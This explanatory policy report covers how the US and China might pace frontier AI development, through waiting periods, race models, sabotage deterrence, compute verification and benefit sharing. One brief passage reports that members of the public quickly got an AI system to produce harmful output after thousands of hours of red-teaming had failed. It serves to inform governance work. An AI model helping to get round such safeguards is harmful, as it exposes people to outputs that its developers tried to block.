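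A waiting period before AI companies could use their best models would reduce the first-mover advantage, because a leader could not immediately use its best model to pull further ahead. A law requiring the wait would also reduce distrust among American companies, since each would know that the others had to wait too.

But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that this rule, with a 60-day wait, would delay superintelligence by only about four months. They used a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. The estimated delay is short because research would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker. The estimate depends on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but it is far below the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

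Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would cause a 37-day delay in the same model. It has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

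Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead would allow. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume at the slowest pace that kept it ahead.

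A visible pause by the United States could work in the trust game by giving China the confidence to hold back. But in a prisoner's dilemma, China would race anyway, and the United States would lose time.

IFP prefers an "if-then" version of pacing. Officials would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

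Companies would lose less under this plan than under an outright pause, because they could still earn money from the same chips. The extra staff might also speed up safety research, in which case a smaller danger would be enough to sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Choosing the thresholds is the hard part, and IFP leaves it to later analysis.

### Whom pacing would favour

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Anthropic already has outside evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring both would force fewer changes on Anthropic than on its rivals. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones.

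Other parts of the plan do not fit the charge that the company is seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and thinks companies should be liable for harm even if they obey the law. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, supports both positions.

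The waiting period could also hurt a leader more than its followers. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same wording, a follower that was catching up might not have to wait. The risk of capture therefore depends largely on details such as who sets the thresholds and whether small developers need the same audits as large ones.

Leavy makes the other main charge, that pacing would help China. Anthropic shares the underlying concern and argues that democracies must lead in AI. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology.

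The earlier estimates allow a rough check of this reply. Suppose a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days and Chinese companies did not slow down at all. The wait would use up more than half of a seven-month lead. The United States would stay ahead, but with little time left for a longer wait or an unexpected delay. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models.

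The export controls Amodei relies on may also undermine the cooperation he hopes for by giving China more reason to race. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow to address a global risk. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and it wants a body outside any single coalition to restrict the most dangerous systems. Other countries might see such a body as more legitimate, but it could do little without the consent of the United States and China.

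### When a limit should end

Under most proposals to limit AI, governments would eventually lift the limits, because a permanent ban would mean giving up large benefits. MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a multi-year record of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and experts agree that these methods would work on superintelligence.

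Finke thinks that progress of this kind would be a better measure of the danger than the alternatives, but expects governments to disagree with the experts. If governments asked a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, some might reject its answer because they were less cautious or worried more about unemployment.

Narrower questions are also hard to answer. Finke gives an example in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

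A fixed term is easier to verify and has good precedents. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, was set to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. But companies that expected a limit on AI to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up development as soon as it ended. The threat of punishment would also deter less near the end, because a country caught cheating would face a race that was about to start anyway.

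A right to withdraw from a treaty makes governments more willing to sign but less able to rely on one another. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

Finke suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. If a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to catch up, members could leave before its data centre was ready. This notice period is short for an international agreement. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

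MIRI's draft agreement requires 12 months' notice before a country withdraws. During that time, the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This removes most of the gain from leaving, but a great power determined to race could refuse to comply. A long notice period guards against a member that wants a head start, but it also makes it harder for members to respond to a country outside the agreement.

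Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members began by studying the problem, but Finke's limits would apply from the start.

Governments would find it easier to postpone the benefits of advanced AI for five years than for an unknown number of decades. But a member that wanted to race could reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke therefore suggests that the agreement could let a smaller group of members approve the next phase.

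### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals can restrain one another without a treaty. They expect that a state that saw a rival about to gain dominance through superintelligence would sabotage the project, probably by hacking it first and attacking data centres if that failed. Because each side would expect this, neither would try to gain dominance that way. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

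The first RAND example shows when the threat of sabotage could deter a country from racing alone. Suppose sabotage would bring that country back to an even race, lowering its payoff from 7 to 3. Joint restraint gives it a payoff of 6, so it would do better under restraint if the chance of sabotage were above 25%. The country that had held back would raise its own payoff from −1 to 3 by attacking, so its threat is believable only if it expects retaliation to lower its payoff by less than 4.

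Sabotage reduces what a country gains by racing when its rival does not, but it does not build trust. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, and both countries have a new reason to hide what they are doing.

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project also has to know when to strike. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but an outsider cannot easily tell what their chips are doing, and a breakthrough in training methods might leave no visible trace. The state may therefore attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for certainty and act too late. Nuclear deterrence does not require this foresight, because a state that survives an attack can still retaliate, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds.

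A strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Katzke and Futerman see the risk of such attacks as a reason not to race, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of them to keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would attack while its rival's programme still looked harmless. If they are right, the threat is weakest early on, when sabotage would be least likely to lead to war, and becomes credible only when both sides have the most to lose.

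MIRI's proposed treaty also relies on force as a last resort, but it would set a numerical limit and have inspectors check compliance. States would know in advance what counted as a violation, so they would be less likely to attack by mistake. A country that had deliberately broken the limit could still retaliate if attacked.

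## How compliance with an agreement could be verified

From the outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions, and the same chips can do both. A government that accepts a limit on training will therefore want verification, meaning ways for each party to an agreement to check that the others comply.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI, and a treaty might have to cover even those secret uses.

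### What a state would have to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state has to show that it used its declared chips as it says it did, and that it has no large collection of undeclared chips. Without the second task, a state could comply with the agreement at the data centres open to inspectors and train prohibited models elsewhere.

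The evidence depends on the promise:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "We have no hidden data centres" | Chip sales records, satellite images, electricity data, intelligence |
| "We have trained no model above this size" | An account of what every large cluster computed, and confidence that no cluster is missing |
| "These chips only serve users" | Power and network measurements, and rechecks of sampled work |
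| "This model passed the agreed tests" | Test results tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact model in use |
| "Nobody is doing banned research" | Interviews, employment records and reports from insiders |

Promises about particular chips are easier to check than promises about a whole country. Inspectors can confirm that a data center only runs models for users by examining that data center. To confirm that nobody in the country trained a model above a certain size, they would have to add up the computation done by every large cluster, including hidden ones.

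### Counting and locating chips

A register of chips would combine the production and sales records of the few companies that make them with declarations by the owners. It would list how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. This would reveal how much compute each company and army has, but not what they do with it.

Governments could start tracking new chips now because the supply chain is concentrated. Chips that companies have already sold, resold or smuggled are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them, aided by mandatory reporting and short-notice inspections. The search would have to extend beyond the United States and China because, according to IFP, developers from both countries use large amounts of compute elsewhere.

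The register would have to be very accurate. Suppose factories have made 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and officials can account for 99% of them. At the speeds that MIRI's draft treaty implies, the missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest the draft allows, in under three hours. Harack and colleagues note that the best graphics cards for gaming are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An agreement would have to include those cards, limit what they can do, or accept a gap in its coverage.

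### Watching from outside

Satellites can photograph construction and detect waste heat, and analysts can look for unusual electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups such techniques under national technical means, which a state can use without the monitored state's permission. These techniques already work and reveal only what a rival could have found out anyway.

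Outside observation is best at finding large sites. With cooling, 100,000 H100 chips draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored sites, draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office block. If developers learn to train well across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, outside observation will miss more training.

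Satellites cannot show what the chips inside a data center are doing, so they are mainly useful for checking whether a state has declared all its data centers. A state that leaves a large one off its list risks a rival finding it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute much as they track the material for nuclear weapons.

### Inspecting data centres

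Inspectors who can enter a data centre can already count the chips, compare the wiring with the declared plan and check the seals on equipment, but these checks don't show what the chips are computing.

Inspectors can most easily confirm that machines are switched off. IFP warns that an agreement relying on today's verification tools would probably require intrusive inspections or data centre shutdowns, so an attempt to pace AI development could turn into a pause. Better verification would let hospitals and businesses keep using AI while a limit was in force.

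Power meters inside a data center could narrow down what its chips are doing. Large training jobs keep chips busy and produce big, coordinated peaks in power use, while serving users tends to produce a lower and steadier draw. According to IFP, early evidence suggests that telling the two workloads apart may be trivial when nobody is trying to hide anything. It is unclear whether this would still work against a determined cheat. A meter exposes little beyond how busy the site is.

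Visits carry more risk for the host, because inspectors may see equipment and layouts that would be useful to a spy. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites now, so that letting inspectors in later is less risky.

### Recording and rechecking computation

Inspectors need records from inside the system to learn what the chips computed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a design that could use existing chips and mostly ordinary components.

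Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between machines and turn each stretch of it into a short string called a hash. Anyone who later sees the original data can confirm that it produces the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. The inspecting state would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the corresponding data into a sealed on-site computing system, which repeats the work. If the results match, the record was accurate, and the system can then check whether the rules allowed that work. The inspectors receive an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "no violation". Several processors from different suppliers would do the same calculation, so the two states would not have to agree on a chip they both trust.

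Harack and colleagues would instead send encrypted data to a neutral data centre. The parties would build and guard it together, and neither could use it to read the other's secrets. Cankaya would keep all confidential data inside the monitored site. A suspicious government should find this easier to accept, but every site would need its own sealed system.

If either design worked perfectly, it would reveal only the agreed answer. Cryptographers have worked on ways to do this for decades, and Lawfare presents their methods as a possible solution to the conflict between openness and secrecy. But a failure could expose a country's most valuable model, which might pass through a machine that the country's main rival helped design.

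Rechecking at this scale still needs research. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, such as proving from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work. Even an honest rerun can fail to match the original, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make it unnecessary to repeat a computation to check it. They are mathematical certificates that a computation followed certain rules, and they reveal nothing else about it. At present they require far too much extra computing for frontier models. IFP cites an industry competition that awarded over $4 million for faster methods and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that enforcement of the compute thresholds in existing AI rules relies on self-reporting by companies.

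Another idea is to use an AI system as the inspector. It would read the secret material, give a one-line answer and then have its memory wiped. IFP expects a constant contest between such inspectors and people trying to fool them.

### One data centre from declaration to recheck

Consider a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, whose owner has agreed to use them only for serving users.

**Declaration.** The owner reports the location, the number of chips and their use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies make such reports regularly and that outside auditors check them. A sample report in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) shows 64% of a company's compute going to research on new capabilities and 19% to serving customers. The owner in our example declares that 100% goes to serving customers.

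Inspectors count 12,500 servers with eight chips each, check the cables and install taps. Each server then produces one record an hour, or 300,000 records a day for the whole site.

**Recheck.** The inspectors pick one record in 10,000 at random, which comes to 30 a day. Now suppose the owner secretly uses 1% of the chips for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. The run takes about 12 days and leaves some 34,700 records. If every record is complete and a recheck always recognises forbidden training, the chance of catching at least one is

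*1 − (1 − sampling rate)^(records from the secret run)*

This comes to 97%. The next table gives the chance for other run sizes and sampling rates.

| Size of secret run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 3% | 29% | 97% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 29% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The sampling rates and hourly records are illustrative, but the same pattern holds for any rates and recording interval. A large run produces so many records that even a very small sample will probably include one of them. Using fewer chips would not help the owner avoid detection, because the run would take longer and leave just as many records.

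Even if a recheck detects forbidden training only half the time, the chance of catching the run of 10²⁴ operations is still 82%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If malfunctions cause one in 1,000 rechecks of honest work to fail, an innocent owner has a 29% chance of at least one failure in the same 12 days. If inspectors wait for two failures before accusing anyone, the chance of falsely accusing that owner is only 5%, but the chance of catching the secret run also drops, from 97% to 86%. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if states treated every technical fault as cheating, and that cheats would feel safer if they could blame every mismatch on a fault. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check and reach a verdict.

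When cheating is likely to be detected, a modest penalty is enough to deter it. In the RAND researchers' first example, the penalty needed to deter a country falls from 10 points at a 10% chance of detection to just over 1 point at 97%. But the 97% applies only to chips that the inspectors know about. A government that wanted to cheat would do it where it was least likely to be caught, so thorough checks at declared sites mainly make it more important to find hidden sites.

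### Checks built into chips

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which shields data during processing and can produce a signed statement about the code that ran. Inspectors could compare the statement with the declaration. In principle, they would get the most precise evidence available while seeing none of the data.

They would, however, have to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A buyer therefore cannot rule out a hidden function. Beijing has already questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 chips, and Washington would be unlikely to rely on a statement signed by a Huawei chip.

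New and stronger chip features would take longer. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to take part, and Harack and colleagues expect that the new chips would need several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI compute. But they think developers could design and install separate devices, such as network taps, after as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues think such devices may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable.

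### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project know about it even if inspecting the computers doesn't expose it. Inspectors could interview researchers and compare their accounts, and governments could protect and reward staff who report violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, along with audits, software and hardware.

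Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they could start almost at once. They are also one of the few ways to check a ban on research, which may leave little trace in a data centre. Their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 100 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% if only ten people know.

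The 2% would vary between countries. An engineer in San Francisco who reports an employer risks their career, while one who exposes a state project in China may risk prison. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but an agreement that relied mainly on insiders would probably reveal more about the more open society. Interviews can also expose trade secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from staff only to support other checks.

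### Why compute limits weaken over time

Verification can show that states are obeying a rule, but not that the rule still serves its purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed them, and inspectors could have truthfully reported full compliance.

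Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot judge a model's training compute from its abilities, which is another reason to want records from the data centre.

How fast a limit weakens depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train when an agreement begins. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, developers could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ operations after about four years. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take two and a half years. At a tenfold rate, which IFP considers possible, it would take two years.

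Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but smaller runs are harder to detect. In the example above, cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations reduces the chance of catching a run at the limit from 97% to 29%, unless inspectors check ten times as many records. After another tenfold cut, a forbidden run would need only 16 H100 chips for a week, but Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

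To slow the decline, MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into more efficient training, which would make verification depend more on interviews and whistleblowers. Larsen and Dean would instead cap the share of compute that companies may spend on research into new capabilities. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Such a cap would also restrict the experiments that lead to efficiency gains. But each permitted experiment would still achieve more as methods improved, and auditors would have to decide which research counts as capability work.

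An agreement could also limit what models can do. Inspectors would test each model in a neutral data centre, using secret questions so that developers could not prepare for them. This could catch a dangerous model even if it was trained with little compute. But inspectors would find the danger only after the developer had trained the model, and their tests might miss it.

### Prototypes, time and money

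According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. Interest is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss the somewhat broader subject of how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Two companies describe early prototypes in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records and repeats the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These are the builders' own accounts, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

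IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI, the US testing body, and industry. The consortium would fund research, give engineers access to hardware and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The data centre would show whether the separate parts work together on real AI workloads at an acceptable cost.

An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, since a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands and a full rack over $3 million. IFP suggests that companies donate some of the equipment. It also proposes a competition in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. It concedes that no competition would match what a real intelligence service might attempt.

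The cost of equipping working data centres is less certain. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that added less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware it monitored. The 100,000 chips in the example would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so the limits would be about $310 million and $31 million. These are design goals, and nobody has yet built a full system to compare them with.

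An American consortium would also have to convince China to trust its technology. IFP acknowledges that Washington's involvement could make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed matters more than international support at this stage. That may be right for prototypes, but if China is supposed to install a device in its own data centres, Chinese engineers would probably need to help design it or at least be able to take it apart.

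### Whether rivals would accept inspection

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China can accept enforceable terms now. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home, though it currently prefers not to. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to secret model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and training methods. Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis, if at all.

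Rechecking in a sealed system could address much of the Chinese objection, since it is supposed to keep weights and methods secret. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so they have fewer weights to keep secret than their American rivals. Training methods and military systems would remain sensitive.

The American objection is about motive, so no device can resolve it. Washington can slow its own companies by law but not Chinese ones, so a treaty becomes attractive only if it wants both to slow down. Some of the pressure for that comes from inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to experts, the laboratories want government-backed checks that hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

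Supporters of verification reply to Chatham House by pointing to nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons despite trusting each other very little. An American research programme, Project Vela, developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests and supported the test ban treaty of 1963. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of checking missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. In 1988, the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in a Joint Verification Experiment. In 1990, they brought into force a limit on the size of underground tests that they had signed in 1974.

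The history of arms control shows that enemies can accept intrusive checks, and that better technology can make a stalled agreement acceptable. But this can take a long time, and AI companies release new models every few months. A training run also doesn't shake the ground thousands of kilometres away, as a nuclear explosion does, so it can't be detected that way. The 1987 treaty was simpler to check than most proposals for AI because it eliminated a whole class of missiles, so finding even one was proof of a violation. The treaty still ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

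The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, is another popular model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods could apply to AI. But the agency's strictest requirements apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections largely by choice. An AI agreement would instead have to focus on the two strongest countries, as the US-Soviet treaties did.

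If Chatham House is right that only a crisis will change minds, the technical work on verification may need to start before one occurs. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. After a similar shock, negotiators might have a few months, but reliable checks on computation could take years to develop.

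## How sharing the benefits could weaken the motive to race

Inspections and penalties discourage racing by adding to its downsides. Benefit sharing, which means giving others access to AI resources, AI systems or the income from them, can instead make winning less important.

In the RAND researchers' first example, winning was worth 10 points, losing was worth 2, and racing took 3 points from each country. Now suppose the winner must give the loser 2 points, so that winning is worth 8 and losing 4.

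| What one country receives | No transfer | Transfer of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | −1 | 1 |

Racing alone now pays less than joint restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game. A country should hold back if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will too. With a transfer of *T*, and a country that races alone still certain to win, restraint can hold when

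*C > (A − B)/2 − T*

Any transfer above 1 is enough here. A transfer of 4 would leave the winner and the loser with 6 each, so neither would have a reason to race.

A point given to a third country weakens the motive to race half as much as a point given to the rival, because it makes winning less attractive without making losing less bad. If the winner gives its 2 points to a third country, a country gets 5 points whether both sides show restraint or it races alone, so the gift has to exceed 2 points before restraint is stable. Ordinary foreign aid has no effect on this choice because a country pays it whether it wins or loses, which lowers every payoff by the same amount.

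### Who would make the winner pay

When both countries hold back, each is as likely to give the 2 points as to receive them, so the transfer leaves the value of restraint at 6. It deters racing only because a country that races alone must also hand over 2 points. The scheme therefore depends on a country that has AGI and has just broken its promise to hold back to keep its promise to share. If the chance that it will share is 50% or less, racing alone is at least as good as restraint.

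No court can compel a great power to hand over money, and voluntary transfers have a poor record. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. They expect this record to make potential recipients sceptical of promises to share AI's benefits.

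*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests ways for the United States to make its promises more believable. It could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the agreement. The two sides could also proceed in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its most advanced AI projects without dismantling them, so that it could restart them if the United States stopped sharing.

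Escrow works only with wealth that already exists, whereas the prize in an AI race is mostly future wealth. Justen also concedes that all these tools may fail late in a race. A country close to a decisive advantage could break almost any commitment with few consequences, and rivals who foresee this might refuse deals they would otherwise want. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could instead help countries make binding commitments, but a government deciding today whether to race would have to rely on a tool that nobody has built. Benefits that begin early are easier to believe in than a large payment after the race ends.

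### Compute, access or income

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by what changes hands: the inputs to AI development, access to finished systems, or money.

| What is shared | Cost | Speed | Who gains first | Danger of spreading hazardous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, data, skills and training methods | High, because chips and engineers are scarce | Quick for cloud computing, years for skills and factories | Local developers | Highest, since recipients can build their own systems |
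| Access to models | Moderate, and falling with the price of use | Quick where people have devices and internet access | People with the skills to use AI | Limited if the provider can monitor use, high if anyone can download the model |
| Income | As high as the donors choose | Slow, because it needs profits, laws and a body to pay out | Anyone the money reaches | Lowest, though money can buy chips |

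Compute is the most flexible input. Governments could pool chips in one centre, as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. They could also pay for cloud computing, which they can later reduce or withdraw. But chips are of little use without data and engineers, and engineers often leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022.

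The sums offered have also been small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to build skills and widen access to AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the compute for one frontier training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. Aid on the scale of the US pledge will not create a new competitor at the frontier, but a much larger programme could. Cloud companies could make this less likely by checking that customers do not use subsidised chips to train high-risk models.

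Access to finished models spares recipients the cost of development, but it can still be expensive. In January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can also limit what it shares. Justen's list of options includes systems one to three generations old, slower versions, and narrow models for tasks such as health care.

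Open models offer no such control. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a United Nations University report, adds that a model that benefits the public in one country may not do so in another, and that shared resources need rules and institutions to be valuable.

Income is the most useful benefit to share because recipients can spend it on clinics or roads as well as AI. A government could tax AI profits and raise its aid budget, or several governments could set up a global fund. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people around the world, so payments would grow with the industry's profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists further channels, including royalties and taxes withheld in the country where the income arises. It argues that the country hosting an AI company has no exclusive claim to the profits, since those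 profits may depend on workers, data and minerals from many other countries.

For a close follower such as China, access that the leader can switch off is a poor substitute for having its own models. American policy has also been to restrict access rather than share it. The United States has controls on chips, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all unavailable to users in China as of January 2025.

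### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a deal that would give each side a continuing reason to comply. In their model, two states can fund research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, and any discovery may be the one that wins the race. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.

Under the pact, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching again, both race from then on. The leader is certain to win, the follower keeps receiving knowledge without doing research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

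Whether both states accept the pact depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the paper's examples, a state loses 4 points a period if it is defeated and gains 1 if it wins, and each discovery has a one-in-ten chance of being decisive. The pact then works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the follower won't give up because its chance of overtaking is too good. If the leader is three or more ahead, it will probably win anyway and sees no reason to share.

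If defeat means losing only 1 point a period, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and follower, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. High stakes can therefore make the pact possible. When the everyday benefits of AI are small, a distant follower will stay out of the race, sometimes without any payment, but when they are very large, the pact fails at every gap.

Sharing knowledge can prevent a race in some cases where paying the follower not to race would fail. If the leader paid the follower to stop, the follower would fall further behind each year until it was no longer a threat, and the payments would end. A follower that foresaw this would start racing earlier, and a leader that expected this might never start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. In other examples, however, only payments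 work.

Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes hold even when the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing research, because cheating costs money and may cause an accident that exposes it. The pact is less secure if the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader would then have to share on a fixed schedule, and the pact might collapse if a run of bad luck left the leader with nothing to share.

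This model is hard to apply to the United States and China. Nobody knows how many "discoveries" a seven-month lead represents, so nobody can tell whether the gap is suitable. Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation and publish many of their own, which reduces what a formal pact could offer them. In the model, sharing stops at the decisive discovery, and the follower then suffers the harm of defeat permanently. It accepts this only because it expects many years of benefits first, so the offer is least attractive when AGI seems close.

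The pact also depends on states being able to share ordinary AI knowledge without handing over the means to build the most dangerous systems. The follower's ability to return to the race gives the leader a reason to keep its word, but would also make a broken pact dangerous.

### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, some of the objectors were capable of building one within a decade.

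The superpowers then accepted a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. Stafford and Trager see the same middling gap in this case as in their model, because several countries were close enough to the bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to value help with nuclear energy more than pursuing a bomb.

About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It is hard to establish how much of this is due to shared technology, since many countries also rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue a bomb, while those that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither finding proves a cause, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to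 ask for a reactor, and one that has no interest in weapons gives up little by signing.

Some scholars deny that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty traded nuclear assistance for a promise not to build weapons. They note that the United States made no commitment to assist the states that renounced weapons, and that it helped some states that never joined. But after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. That requirement persuaded some countries to sign, which suggests that sharing works better with conditions attached.

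The main limit of the treaty as a guide to AI is that it discouraged new countries from joining the nuclear race, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for most of the Cold War. A similar bargain over AI might dissuade a country such as France or the United Arab Emirates from seeking the most dangerous systems but leave the two leading countries free to race.

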